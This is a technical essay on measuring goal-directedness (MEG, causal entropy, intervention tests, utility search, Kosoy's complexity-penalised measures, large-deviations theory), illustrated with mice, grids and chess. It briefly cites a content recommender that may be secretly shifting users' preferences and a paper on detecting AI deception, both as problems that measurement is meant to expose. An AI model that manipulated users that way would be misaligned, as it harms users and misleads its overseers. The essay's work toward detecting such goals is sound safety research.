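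Filtering can also wrongly predict what a goal-seeking system will do. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) reviews a framework that weights each run of random play in proportion to the exponential of its reward. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 2, and a risky action gives 4 or −10 with equal probability. The safe action's weight is e², or 7.4, and the risky action's is the average of e⁴ and e⁻¹⁰, or 27.3. The framework predicts that the system takes the risky action 79% of the time, although that action's average reward is −3. Among runs with the risky action, the reweighting reduces the chance of the −10 result from 1 in 2 to about 1 in 1.2 million.

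As in Gleave and Toyer's shortcut example, the model lets the agent control the dynamics if it accepts a penalty. Levine explains that an agent with even a little of this control would use it to keep risky actions from ending in disaster. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) describes the next state as if it would "conspire" to make good outcomes more likely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the resulting optimism an artifact of exact inference, and *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) describes the same bias in planning toward a goal.

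The solution is to hold the dynamics and the starting state at their true probabilities and let only the policy vary. The risky action is then weighted by its average reward of −3, which gives it a weight of e⁻³, or 0.05. The predicted chance of taking it falls from 79% to 0.7%.

MEG gets the same protection from causal entropy. Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of whole runs is the causal entropy plus the entropy of the environment's transitions. Maximizing the total therefore favors actions with uncertain results. Suppose one step takes a mouse to a particular square, while another takes it onto ice, where it slides to one of four squares at random. With no goal at all, the policy with the highest entropy over whole runs steps onto the ice 80% of the time, because this makes all five possible runs equally likely. The policy with the highest causal entropy does so 50% of the time, because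 only the mouse's own choice counts. (Over long runs, filtering on success raises further questions, which belong with the amount of behavior to observe.)

### The states a policy visits

MEG averages over the situations a system actually encounters. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can therefore have arbitrarily different scores, for example if they take different actions in the starting state and then spend their time in different parts of the environment.

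In a hypothetical building, the first room has two doors. Behind the left door are 20 forks with two exits each, and only one sequence of turns leads to cheese. Behind the right door are similar corridors without any cheese. Two mice have the same policy at every fork, and it always takes the correct turns behind the left door. The mice differ only in that the first goes through the left door and the second through the right.

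The first mouse makes 21 correct choices and always gets the cheese, so its MEG is 21 × log 2 = 14.6 nats. The second mouse never gets the cheese. A mouse that moves at random almost never does either, so the second mouse's MEG is less than a millionth of a nat. Adding more forks would widen the gap without limit.

The second mouse's score is correct for the corridors it visits, where nothing it does is evidence that it wants cheese, but the score poorly predicts what would happen if someone locked the right door. If we start this mouse just behind the left door, its MEG is 13.9 nats. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness doesn't imply a lack of goal-directedness.

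Testing an agent in familiar situations can also overstate how well a goal explains its behavior. If the cheese always sits on a yellow square, a mouse that heads for yellow squares gets the maximum score for seeking cheese.

### Scoring actions and rerunning the environment

Scoring actions instead of outcomes prevents noise from hiding good choices. It requires a record of what the system did and what it could observe at the time, and a decision about what counts as an action. For the toy car, the action is the angle of the wheels. If an observer counted the car's position instead, the bowl would again contribute to the score.

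A record of actions doesn't show which actions serve a goal. To find out, the measurer can rerun the environment with other policies. If a thousand cars that steer at random all end up at the bottom of the bowl, then the measured car's ending up there isn't evidence of a goal. Starting the runs in different places also reveals behavior like the second mouse's. Reruns are easy in a simulator but usually impossible when the agent is a company or a government, since nobody can repeat the last ten years with different decisions. A model of the environment can sometimes replace reruns, but then its errors affect the score.

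Reruns can mislead when something in the environment compensates for the system. Filan describes such a case in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. He imagines playing Go and choosing moves that make him more likely to win. Without his knowledge, the Go master Shin Jinseo stands behind him, ready to take over if he vanishes or starts playing very badly. Suppose Filan wins 70% of the time and Shin would win 95%. Removing Filan or replacing his moves with random ones would then raise his side's chance of winning, so by either comparison he seems to be trying to lose.

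MEG would have the same problem if the dynamics included Shin. Good moves would lower the chance of winning, so the goal of losing would predict them best. One commenter replied that failing to let Shin play really would be a shortcoming if Filan's only goal were for his side to win, but pointed out that Filan doesn't know Shin is there. This suggests measuring a player's effect on the result using the environment as it is, but inferring the player's goal using the environment as the player believes it to be.

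### Changing the environment to see whether behavior adapts

Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its prices to maximize profit would probably pass this test, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a bottle's neck would fail, because it keeps the water in as well as a lid does but wouldn't adapt to a wider neck. They see this test as an advantage over the method of Orseau and colleagues, which considers only what a system actually does and so may classify it as an agent when its behavior suits its environment by luck.

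The liver passes this test more easily for health than for money. If an insurer began paying people more when their livers failed, their livers would presumably keep cleaning the blood, which is a reason not to say that livers optimize people's bank balances.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the full test with a mouse on ice. The mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3.

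The model has three ordinary variables: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Each also has a *mechanism*, the rule that determines it. These are the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice and the probabilities for the cheese's location. The test then works like this:

1. Change one mechanism, hold all the others except one fixed, and see whether the remaining one responds. If the cheese is now on the right with probability 0.1, a mouse that knows this starts choosing left. It also switches if the ice now carries it the wrong way 75% of the time. The policy therefore responds to both mechanisms.
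2. Check whether the response depends on the choice having consequences. If the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, its policy should stop responding to where the cheese is. A variable that went on responding would be changing for some other reason.
3. Find out what the mouse values for its own sake. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it stops caring how slippery the ice is, so position was only a means. Nothing in the model lies beyond getting the cheese, so the algorithm labels that variable as the utility.

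Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure identifies every decision and goal correctly under certain assumptions. Agents must respond optimally to every change and break ties consistently, and the experimenter must be able to set each mechanism to any deterministic rule. Another assumption excludes some ordinary cases, such as two agents with the same goal. When a robot shares the goal of the human it helps, the algorithm labels them as a single agent.

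These conditions are hard to meet in an experiment. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, commented on zac_kenton's post about it that the paper's main value is conceptual clarification, and that whether practical algorithms exist is "almost irrelevant". MacDermott and colleagues list practicality among MEG's advantages over the test.

Systems can adapt to different degrees. One of Filan's commenters imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, which would stay on its bottle in far more circumstances than an ordinary cap, even when people tried hard to remove it. In their 2023 post, MacDermott and colleagues propose measuring how quickly and effectively a system adapts, and to which changes. In the ice example, after the cheese moves, a mouse that keeps going right gets it 30% of the time instead of 70%. If the mouse takes 50 trials to switch, it loses 20 pieces of cheese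 on average compared with one that switches at once.

### What intervention cannot settle

A system that doesn't adapt may not know about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish changes the mouse can learn about over many trials from a change in a single trial, which gives it no chance to adapt. The same commenter who discussed Filan's Go game gives a harder case. Alice likes paintings and lives in a room with a button. People have given her overwhelming evidence that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, so she presses it regularly, but it actually destroys them. If someone secretly rewired the button to create paintings, she would keep pressing it as before. An experimenter who ignored her beliefs might conclude first that she wants to destroy paintings and then, after the rewiring, that she doesn't care about them. The commenter sees two difficult options. The experimenter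 can judge all agents by one set of prior beliefs, which makes agents with other beliefs look silly, or try to extract each agent's own beliefs.

It can also be unclear which system did the adapting. If someone replaced a heater with a cooler, the existing thermostat would still turn the cooler on when the room was cold. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the thermostat alone isn't an agent, but the thermostat together with its design process is, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most policies from reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards. Once training ends, the policy is frozen and generally won't adapt, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment. Failing the adaptation test is therefore weak evidence that a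 frozen policy is harmless, because the policy may still competently pursue the goal that training gave it. The test applies more directly to a language model that can learn about a change from its prompt.

The result depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the model of the ice leaves out the cheese, the algorithm labels the mouse's goal as its position. Kenton and colleagues accept this and say that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the chosen variables.

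No finite set of interventions can rule out every alternative goal. Moving the cheese off the yellow square distinguishes a mouse that wants cheese from one that wants yellow squares, but not from one that follows the smell of cheese. To test for the last possibility, the experimenter has to think of smell and then separate it from the cheese.

Finally, an experimenter has to run a system to see how it adapts. Filan wants a definition that someone could check by inspecting an algorithm, partly because one purpose of recognizing optimizers is to avoid running them. In a later review of the post, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed such a definition.

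## Searching for a goal that nobody has named

An observer may have to search for a system's goal. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a company that suspects its content recommender is trying to change what users like, but doesn't know in which direction. Scoring the system for every possible utility function and keeping the highest score would always find one that fits the system's behavior perfectly, even for a system that has no goal.

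The mouse that always goes left scores zero for seeking cheese. If going left is worth 1 and going right is worth 0, its MEG is 0.69 nats, the maximum. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give the general recipe. For a deterministic policy π, let

R(s,a) = 1 if π picks a in state s, and 0 otherwise

Any departure from π costs some reward, so π is the only policy that is optimal in every state.

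McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove a similar theorem for an observer who can choose the system's beliefs as well as its goal. For any deterministic policy, the observer can suppose that the system believes a single deviation would destroy all hope of success. The policy is then uniquely optimal given that belief. A random policy can't be uniquely optimal in this framework, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies and at least one of them does just as well. (Limited memory can change this. A driver who can't remember which exits they have passed may do best by deciding at random whether to turn off.)

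McGregor and colleagues call their theorem "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", because it means that being optimal for some goal gives behavior no special feature an observer could test for. They suspect that such contrived beliefs would rarely if ever help explain a real agent, but their framework can't rank one explanation above another.

The freedom to choose which beliefs to attribute is a particular problem with language models. Someone who sees a dog run to the kitchen can assume it wants food and infer that it believes there is food there. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we are often unsure of both an AI system's goals and its beliefs, so many combinations of the two fit the same behavior.

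### Scoring regularity instead of a goal

One way to avoid the search is to measure how unusual the behavior is without asking what it is for. Biehl and Polani (2015), in *Apparent actions and apparent goal-directedness*, reason that any direction in a system's behavior shows up as a pattern, and that patterns make a record easier to compress. They define apparent goal-directedness as

length of the record − length of the compressed record

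and suggest estimating it with an ordinary compression program such as gzip.

This is a reasonable test for randomness. There are far fewer short files than long ones, so most long files can't be compressed much, and a random record shrinks by n bits or more with probability at most about 2⁻ⁿ. A particle jostled by molecules therefore scores very low, as Biehl and Polani say it should. But a ball thrown through the air scores high, because the equations of motion compress its path.

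A clock scores higher still. If we record the position of its second hand once a second for a day, using one byte each time, the record is 691,200 bits long. Gzip can shrink it to less than 8,000 bits because the same 60 bytes keep repeating, so the clock's score is over 680,000 bits.

Biehl and Polani would exclude the clock by also requiring *apparent actions*. An apparent action occurs when the observer sees the same thing twice, with the same memory both times, but something different follows. A working clock never produces one, and neither does the ball if the observer remembers its previous position. A thief trying one safe combination after another produces apparent actions, and the record of the thief's attempts is also slightly compressible because no combination occurs twice.

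The extra requirement doesn't solve the problem. If the clock's hand sticks at random one second in ten, the same reading can be followed by different readings, so the clock shows apparent actions. An ideal compressor would still need only 0.47 bits per second instead of 8, so the clock passes both tests. A mouse that always goes straight to the cheese fails the extra requirement, because it shows no apparent actions to an observer who can see the cheese and has learned the mouse's habits.

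### Restricting what a goal can refer to

MacDermott and colleagues keep the search but limit what the goal can be about. The observer picks a set of *target variables*, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and considers only utility functions of those variables. The unknown-utility version of MEG is the highest known-utility MEG of any of these functions.

If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three utility functions to try: cheese is better, no cheese is better, or it makes no difference. The mouse that always goes left now scores zero, because none of the three helps predict its behavior. If the target is the mouse's final position, the same mouse scores 0.69 nats again.

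The target has to include something the system can affect, but it can also include things the system can't affect. Suppose someone picks the kitchen or the garage at random and tells a robot to go there, and the robot always obeys. If the target is only the room it ends up in, the robot scores zero, because it goes to each room half the time. If the target also includes the instruction, the utility function "be in the room named" predicts every move and the robot scores 0.69 nats.

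If the target includes the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score again. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would not be very insightful. Leaving out the actions may not be enough, though. In a maze without wind or other randomness, the sequence of squares an agent visits reveals every move it made. If the utility function could reward one exact sequence of squares, it would fit any deterministic policy perfectly.

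A target can also be too narrow. If the recommender is changing users' politics and the company measures only their taste in music, the score may be close to zero. The score also depends on how finely the observer divides the target into outcomes.

### Finding the best utility function

For large sets of utility functions, MacDermott and colleagues use a neural network whose adjustable parameters θ determine the utility of each state. Their Algorithm 2 follows the same steps as the known-utility method, but each time it adjusts the rationality parameter β, it also adjusts θ in the direction

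E_π[∇u] − E_β[∇u]

Here ∇u is how the utility changes with θ, E_π is the average under the system's policy, and E_β is the average under the policy that the current θ and β predict. This raises the utility of states the system visits more often than predicted and lowers the utility of states it visits less often.

(The exact slope for θ also has a factor of β. Leaving it out changes only the size of the steps as long as β is positive.)

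The result is a lower bound. Some utility function in the set does at least as well as the θ and β at which the algorithm stops, but the algorithm may have stopped at a local maximum and missed a better one. If the observer estimates the expected utilities by sampling, even the lower bound is approximate.

The local maxima come from the neural network. If each state has its own adjustable utility, the predictive accuracy has no local maximum below the global one, for the same reason as with β alone. For a grid of 40 squares, a table of 40 numbers would therefore be a safer choice than a network.

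### CliffWorld with larger goals

MacDermott and colleagues tested this on CliffWorld, the windy grid from their known-utility experiments, using a network that assigned a utility to each state. They enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and measured the goal-directedness of an optimal policy for each version. The ± figures show how much the results varied between random starting points for the network.

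| Squares in the goal region | MEG for the true reward (nats) | MEG for the best utility function found (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The first row shows that the lower bound can be too low. The true reward is a utility function over states, so a perfect search would have found at least 37.8 nats if the network could represent that reward. The actual search fell 3.5 nats short on average.

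In the other rows, the score for the true reward is much lower. MacDermott and colleagues attribute this to more policies doing well when the goal is easier, although the slight rise from three squares to four doesn't fit that explanation. The score for the best utility function stays high because the policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the policy better than the true reward does.

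Suppose, for example, that an agent faces 16 doors, its goal is to be behind any one of four of them, and it always takes the nearest of the four. It scores log(16/4) = 1.39 nats for its real goal and log 16 = 2.77 nats for the goal of being behind that nearest door. The search returns the second goal, which wrongly predicts what the agent would do if someone locked that door. A high score from a search is evidence that some goal predicts the behavior in the situations the observer measured, but the goal found may be narrower than the agent's real one.

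The search made an even bigger difference for policies that sometimes move at random. When one action in ten was random, the true reward scored 2.4 nats and the utility function found by the search scored 26.1. With half the actions random, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9. This is probably because the network could learn utilities that counted the agent's mistakes as less bad, for instance by giving the cliff a smaller penalty. Someone who wants to know whether a policy is goal-directed at all may prefer the higher scores, since they are less sensitive to small errors. But the utility functions that produce them are probably not the reward for which MacDermott and colleagues computed the policy.

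### Goals for next week and goals for tomorrow

A system's real target may lie too far in the future to measure. MacDermott and colleagues prove that an observer can sometimes measure something earlier instead. Let T be the distant target and S a set of variables between the system's decisions and T. If S blocks every path between the decisions and T in the causal diagram, then

MEG for S ≥ MEG for T

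where both are maximums over all utility functions of the variables in question.

Suppose a saver will have either $0 or $100 tomorrow, and that the chance of affording a trip next week is 0.2 with $0 and 0.9 with $100. Any given policy has the same expected utility for a saver who values only the trip, at 1, as for one who values only tomorrow's balance, at 0.2 for $0 and 0.9 for $100. The two utility functions therefore predict the same behavior. The general proof applies the same method to every T, giving each value of S the expected utility that follows from it. The search over S therefore includes every prediction available in the search over T, and possibly better ones.

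The condition matters because the chance of each later outcome, given S, has to be the same whatever policy the system follows. This fails for a cheese-seeking mouse if S is only its final position. A mouse that ends up on the left is certain to have the cheese if it follows the cheese, but has only a 0.5 chance of having it if it always goes left. The mouse that follows the cheese scores 0.69 nats for cheese but zero for position, because it goes to each side half the time. If S also includes the cheese's location, the condition holds and the mouse scores 0.69 nats for S too.

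MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an agent with a goal for next week must also look goal-directed toward tomorrow. For this to hold, "tomorrow" has to include everything through which the agent can affect next week. Someone who is saving for a trip while also making friends who might pay for it could look less goal-directed toward tomorrow's bank balance than toward the trip. The theorem also means a high score for S doesn't show the agent values S for its own sake.

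### What a search costs

The other main solution is to let goals refer to anything, but penalize complicated ones. The size of the penalty is derived from the probability of finding a good match by chance.

For one goal chosen in advance, a system drawn from the baseline gets a tail-probability score of s bits or more with probability at most 2⁻ˢ. If an observer tries M goals, the probability that at least one of them scores s bits is at most the sum of the M probabilities:

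M × 2⁻ˢ = 2^−(s − log₂ M)

A best score of s bits from M goals therefore counts as only s − log₂ M bits. Trying 1,024 goals subtracts 10 bits from the score. Statisticians use the same reasoning, called the Bonferroni correction, when they test many hypotheses on one set of data.

The penalty can differ between goals. Suppose the observer describes each goal in a code where no description is the beginning of another. If k is the length of a goal's description in bits, then the numbers 2⁻ᵏ for all the goals add up to at most 1. The probability that any goal scores t bits more than the length of its description is at most the sum of 2^−(k + t) over all goals, which is at most 2⁻ᵗ. So a goal that takes k bits to describe must score more than k bits before it counts as evidence. With M equally long descriptions, k is log₂ M, which gives the first result again.

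For example, suppose a robot wanders around a building with 1,024 rooms, and a robot moving at random would be equally likely to end up in any of them. In four separate runs, it ends up in room 417 each time. An observer who had no goal in mind beforehand considers three kinds:

| Goal | Bits earned | Bits to describe | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| End in exactly these four rooms, in this order | 40 | 40 | 0 |
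| Always end in room 417 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Always end in an odd-numbered room | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The first goal fits any four runs, so it never yields a net gain. The second gains nothing overall from the first run, then 10 bits from each later run, because the first run identifies the room and the others test it. The third takes few bits to specify but predicts little. Since the observer considered three kinds of goal, specifying which kind takes another log₂ 3 = 1.6 bits, which leaves a net gain of 28.4 bits for room 417.

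The same calculation gives a net score of zero to Yudkowsky's imagined mind that wanted one particular string of 30 coin flips. The string scores 30 bits, but someone could have named any of 2³⁰ strings afterward, so the deduction for the search is also 30 bits. A target variable can reduce this deduction by limiting the number of utility functions to try. When the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are only three, so the deduction is at most 1.6 bits.

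Unknown-utility MEG includes no such penalty. If the observer knows the policy exactly, there is no sampling error to correct. But if the observer estimates MEG from recorded runs, fitting a whole network to them can inflate the score much more than fitting β alone. The observer could avoid this by choosing the utility function on some of the runs and computing the score on the others.

### Kosoy's tail-probability measure

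Vanessa Kosoy's measure applies the same charge to policies. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, define the intelligence of a program as a tail-probability score over policies. Their theory treats agents as programs running inside the universe and uses losses instead of utilities, but the formula has a simple equivalent:

g(U) = −log₂ P(a random policy does at least as well by U as the system's own policy)

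To decide which goal a program has, Kosoy gives each utility function U a weight proportional to 2^(g(U) − K(U)), where K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of U (the length of the shortest program that computes it). The best goal is the one with the highest value of g(U) − K(U), and that value also measures how much of an agent the program is. Kosoy wanted this method for an AI that would identify its user and work out what the user values. The proposal was called PreDCA until it became "Physicalist Superimitation" in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023).

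One reader objected that if the random policies are uniform over all sequences of actions, then with enough actions, the reader's goal under this measure would apparently be to act as an exact copy of their brain would. The objection is correct. Suppose a robot has four actions and a control program of 8 million bits. The goal "do exactly what this program does" takes about 8 million bits to describe and scores 2 bits per action. At ten actions a second, its total score exceeds its description length in less than five days, and the gap keeps growing. Suppose the robot also has a real goal of 1,000 bits that allows two of the four actions at every step. This goal scores 1 bit per action, so after subtracting description lengths, the copying goal overtakes it in the second week.

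Listing the actions in the goal produces no net gain. Each action divides the probability by the number of actions N, which gains log₂ N bits, but the symbol that specifies the action also takes log₂ N bits. Another reader thought such a list would be enough because each action adds only one symbol to the goal. The copying goal produces a net gain only because a program of fixed length can produce behavior of any length.

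That net score is the length of the behavior minus the length of its shortest description, which is essentially Biehl and Polani's compressibility. Penalizing complicated goals while keeping a uniform baseline therefore makes a clock count as goal-directed again, because "move like a clock" is a short goal that a clock achieves on every tick.

To address this, Kosoy draws the random policies from a simplicity prior, which gives a policy with a program of k bits a probability of about 2⁻ᵏ. The robot's own program then has a probability of about 2^−8,000,000, however long it runs, so no goal can score more than about 8 million bits. The copying goal takes about that many bits to describe, so its score no longer exceeds its description length. If a clock can be described in 100 bits, no goal can score more than about 100 bits for it.

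In the building with 1,024 rooms, suppose that "keep the wall on your right" always leads to room 417 and takes 8 bits to describe. A policy drawn at random from the simplicity prior then reaches the room every time with probability at least 2⁻⁸, so the goal scores at most 8 bits. Subtracting the 10 bits needed to specify the room makes the score negative, even after a thousand runs. If the robot instead starts somewhere new each time, with different doors locked, and no policy simpler than 50 bits always reaches the room, the goal could score about 50 bits, or about 40 after the subtraction.

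### Making the policy do hard work

A simplicity prior based only on program length has a serious weakness, because it keeps g(U) − K(U) from being much more than the length of a planner. "Try every possibility and pick the best one for U" is a short program, only as long as U plus a planner, and with unlimited time it plays perfect chess. Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices has the same limit.

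Kosoy's earlier definition deals with this by charging for computation. It says that a policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is some utility function U and some set of beliefs ζ such that every policy π′ that does at least as well satisfies

C(π′) ≥ C(U) + KL(ζ₀, ζ) + g

C measures a program's complexity as a sum, with adjustable weights, of its length, the logarithms of its preparation and running times, and the memory it needs for each stage. Because C uses the logarithm of time, searching through 2ⁿ possibilities adds about as much to C as writing an n-bit answer into the program. ζ₀ is a simplicity prior over environments, and the KL divergence from it to ζ is the penalty for strange beliefs.

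This definition rules out both tricks from the start of the section. A utility function that rewards exactly what π does is about as complex as π, so g is close to zero. The belief that any deviation would destroy all hope must also describe the policy, so it should be complex too. A commenter objected that a short wrapper can turn any policy into a reward function, so a policy could never be much more complex than its goal. Kosoy replied that this is true of the contrived reward function but may not be true of others, and the definition needs only one exception.

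Chess has roughly 10¹²⁰ possible games, or 2³⁹⁹. If only program length and running time count, and each doubling of the time adds one bit, exhaustive search comes to about 400 bits more than the planner and the goal together. A perfect chess player's g can therefore be at most about 400 bits plus the length of the planner, however many games it wins. With the uniform baseline, its g would grow with every move.

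The two definitions are closely related. Kosoy points out that once U and ζ are fixed, g in the earlier definition is essentially Yudkowsky's score, with policies as the outcomes and 2^−C as the baseline. The simplest policy that does well enough often accounts for much of the tail probability, so its complexity is a rough guide to the score.

Neither definition is ready to use on a real system. No program can compute K for every input, and finding the simplest policy that does well enough is generally infeasible. The values also depend on the programming language. Switching languages changes every complexity by at most a constant, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that the constant can be arbitrarily large. A difference of 30 bits between two goals may therefore mean little, unless the observer wrote down the code for goals in advance, as in the rooms example.

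### Simplicity and the right goal

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity can't identify what someone wants if we don't know how rational they are. They split a policy into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns rewards into behavior with whatever biases the person has. Three degenerate explanations are about as simple as any:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces this policy regardless of the reward.
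- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and the planner greedily picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and the planner greedily picks the action with the lowest reward.

An explanation with believable desires and biases is likely to be longer. Even if we found it, reversing both the reward and the planner would give an explanation of nearly the same length in which the person wants the opposite. Observing more behavior wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy. They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about people's desires or planning that observation alone can't supply.

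Kosoy's measures avoid these particular explanations. They look for a goal much simpler than the policy, while Armstrong and Mindermann look for the shortest explanation overall, so a reward function that copies the policy gains nothing. They also give a goal credit only when the policy does well by it. If a policy is among the best for U, it is among the worst for the opposite of U, where nearly every random policy does at least as well and g is close to zero. (MEG scores a goal and its opposite equally.)

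But giving credit only for success is an assumption about rationality, and it works poorly for someone who keeps making the same mistake. A smoker who wants to quit and keeps failing would probably score higher for the goal of smoking than for the goal of quitting.

Kosoy once conjectured, against Armstrong's view, that sufficiently intelligent agents have well-defined goals. If a policy scores high enough for two different goals, acting optimally for one should serve the other almost as well. The observer could then help the agent without knowing which of the two goals it really had. Kosoy later thought that the formal version was false, but that some alternative might hold.

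## Deciding how much behavior to observe

A mouse that chooses its path by coin flip gets the cheese half the time, so one successful run is weak evidence that a mouse is looking for it. A good record over many runs is harder to explain by luck. *Large-deviations theory*, the branch of probability that deals with unusual averages, describes how quickly luck becomes an implausible explanation as the number of runs grows.

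Suppose a mouse gets the cheese in 80% of its runs. The chance that a coin-flipping mouse does at least as well over n runs shrinks roughly as exp(−0.193n), where 0.193 is the KL divergence, in nats, of the 80% policy from the uniform one. For 50 runs, this gives 6.5 in 100,000, while the exact chance of 40 or more successes is 1.2 in 100,000.

The gap arises because the exponential formula leaves out two factors: the chance that the 80% mouse gets exactly 40 successes, and the results above 40. Any one sequence of 40 successes and 10 misses has probability 0.5⁵⁰ for the coin-flipping mouse and 0.8⁴⁰ × 0.2¹⁰ for the 80% mouse. The first number is exp(−0.193 × 50), or about 6.5 in 100,000, times the second. The 80% mouse gets exactly 40 successes only 14% of the time, so the coin-flipping mouse does so with a probability of 0.14 × 6.5, or 0.91, in 100,000. Results above 40 add another 0.28.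 The omitted factors matter less as the record grows, because their combined effect changes only about as fast as the square root of n.

| Runs | Exact chance of at least 80% successes | Tail-probability score per run (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.335 |
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.291 |
| 50 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.227 |
| 500 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.198 |
| Limit | | 0.193 |

### Cramér's and Sanov's theorems

Harald Cramér, who was trying to work out the distribution of insurance claims, published the general result in 1938. Let X be the utility of one run under the baseline, and let s be an average higher than the baseline's expected utility. Cramér's theorem states that for independent runs

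P(average utility of n runs ≥ s) ≈ exp(−n × I(s))

I(s) = the maximum over k of [k × s − log E(exp(kX))]

where E is the baseline's average. The sign ≈ means that the two sides agree except for factors that grow or shrink more slowly than an exponential. I(s) is the rate function. If cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1, the 80% mouse averages 0.6. The best k is then log 2, and I(0.6) is 0.193. (The theorem needs E(exp(kX)) to be finite for some positive k, which rules out baselines with heavy-tailed utilities.)

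Sanov's theorem is about the whole histogram of results. If the baseline gives outcomes the probabilities p, the chance that their actual frequencies over n runs come out close to r is

P(frequencies close to r) ≈ exp(−n × KL(r, p))

Ludwig Boltzmann got the same result for particles in a gas 80 years before Sanov (Burenev, Cloete and colleagues, 2025, *An introduction to large deviations with applications in physics*).

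Many histograms can produce the same average, but the most probable one largely determines how likely that average is. Take three outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4 that are equally likely under the baseline. If a long record of n baseline outcomes averages at least 3, their frequencies are almost certainly close to 0.16, 0.36 and 0.48. That histogram has a KL divergence of 0.085 nats from the baseline, the smallest of any histogram with an average of at least 3, so the chance of averaging at least 3 shrinks as exp(−0.085n).

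### How the three scores are related

These theorems connect the tail-probability score, Garrabrant's measure and MEG. The connection follows from standard results in a few steps, but apparently nobody has published it.

1. Treat n independent runs as a single outcome and rank such outcomes by total utility. The tail-probability score is then −log P(the baseline's total is at least as high as the system's).
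2. Suppose the system's results follow a distribution q that does better than the baseline. Over many runs its average utility settles at E_q[u]. By Cramér's theorem, the score divided by n tends to I(E_q[u]).
3. By Sanov's theorem, I(E_q[u]) is the minimum of KL(r, p) over all distributions r with E_r[u] ≥ E_q[u]. This is Garrabrant's measure with the two distributions swapped.
4. Now suppose that each run is the same single choice, that the action alone determines the utility, and that the baseline is the uniform policy. The best prediction in MEG then beats the uniform policy by the maximum over β of [β × E_q[u] − log E(exp(βX))]. This is Cramér's formula with β in place of k.

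For the 80% mouse, all three quantities equal 0.193 nats per run. The value of k in Cramér's formula is log 2, which is also the mouse's rationality parameter.

Garrabrant's original order, KL(p, r), is the rate in Sanov's theorem at which the probability that a system with distribution r produces a record like the baseline's falls exponentially as the record gets longer. A system that always gets the best outcome never produces such a record, so its score is infinite.

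The fourth step fails when the utility depends on chance as well as on the action. In the earlier game where the better option wins 60% of the time, the pooled results score 0.02 nats per round, while MEG is 0.69. The scores also differ for a system that does worse than the baseline, because its tail-probability score per run tends to zero but its MEG can be high.

Pooling the runs fixes a flaw in Yudkowsky's measure. The gamble between 0 and 4 beats the safe 3 when each run is scored separately. Scoring total utility over a long record gives the safe action 0.12 bits per run and the gamble almost nothing, because the gamble averages less than the baseline. *Measuring Optimization Power* hints at this by suggesting that someone who knows the utility function and measures the consequences repeatedly might be able to score an action instead of an outcome. A ranking is no longer enough, however,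 because adding ranks doesn't give a total utility.

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposed measuring how rare the system's *expected* utility would be as a single draw from the baseline. If baseline utilities follow a normal distribution and the system averages one standard deviation above the mean, this gives about 2.7 bits. But expected utility is an average over many runs, and averages vary much less than single draws. The average of 25 baseline runs would be at least that high only once in 3.5 million tries, which is 21.7 bits. Over many runs, each additional run adds 0.5 nats, or 0.72 bits.

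### What a lucky record looks like

Suppose someone runs a huge number of coin-flipping mice and keeps only those that got the cheese in 80% of their runs. According to the *Gibbs conditioning principle*, the records that remain look like independent draws from a different distribution:

new probability of x = exp(k × u(x)) × p(x) / E(exp(kX))

The value of k is chosen to give the selected average. For the mice, k is log 2, which doubles the weight of a success and halves the weight of a miss. The odds of success become 4 to 1, so the selected records look as if they came from a mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time.

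The resemblance is approximate for long records in general, but exact for the mice. If a record has 40 successes in 50 runs, every order of successes and misses is equally likely for both kinds of mouse, so nothing else in the record can help us tell the two kinds apart.

The new distribution is also the maximum entropy policy that MEG uses to predict behavior, so MEG describes a goal-seeker's behavior with the same distribution as lucky records. A system that always gets the 3 has a MEG of only 0.09 nats, and its behavior is hard to explain with this particular utility function. But it is easy to distinguish from luck, because lucky records that average 3 contain plenty of 0s and 4s, and the baseline produces n 3s in a row with probability 3⁻ⁿ.

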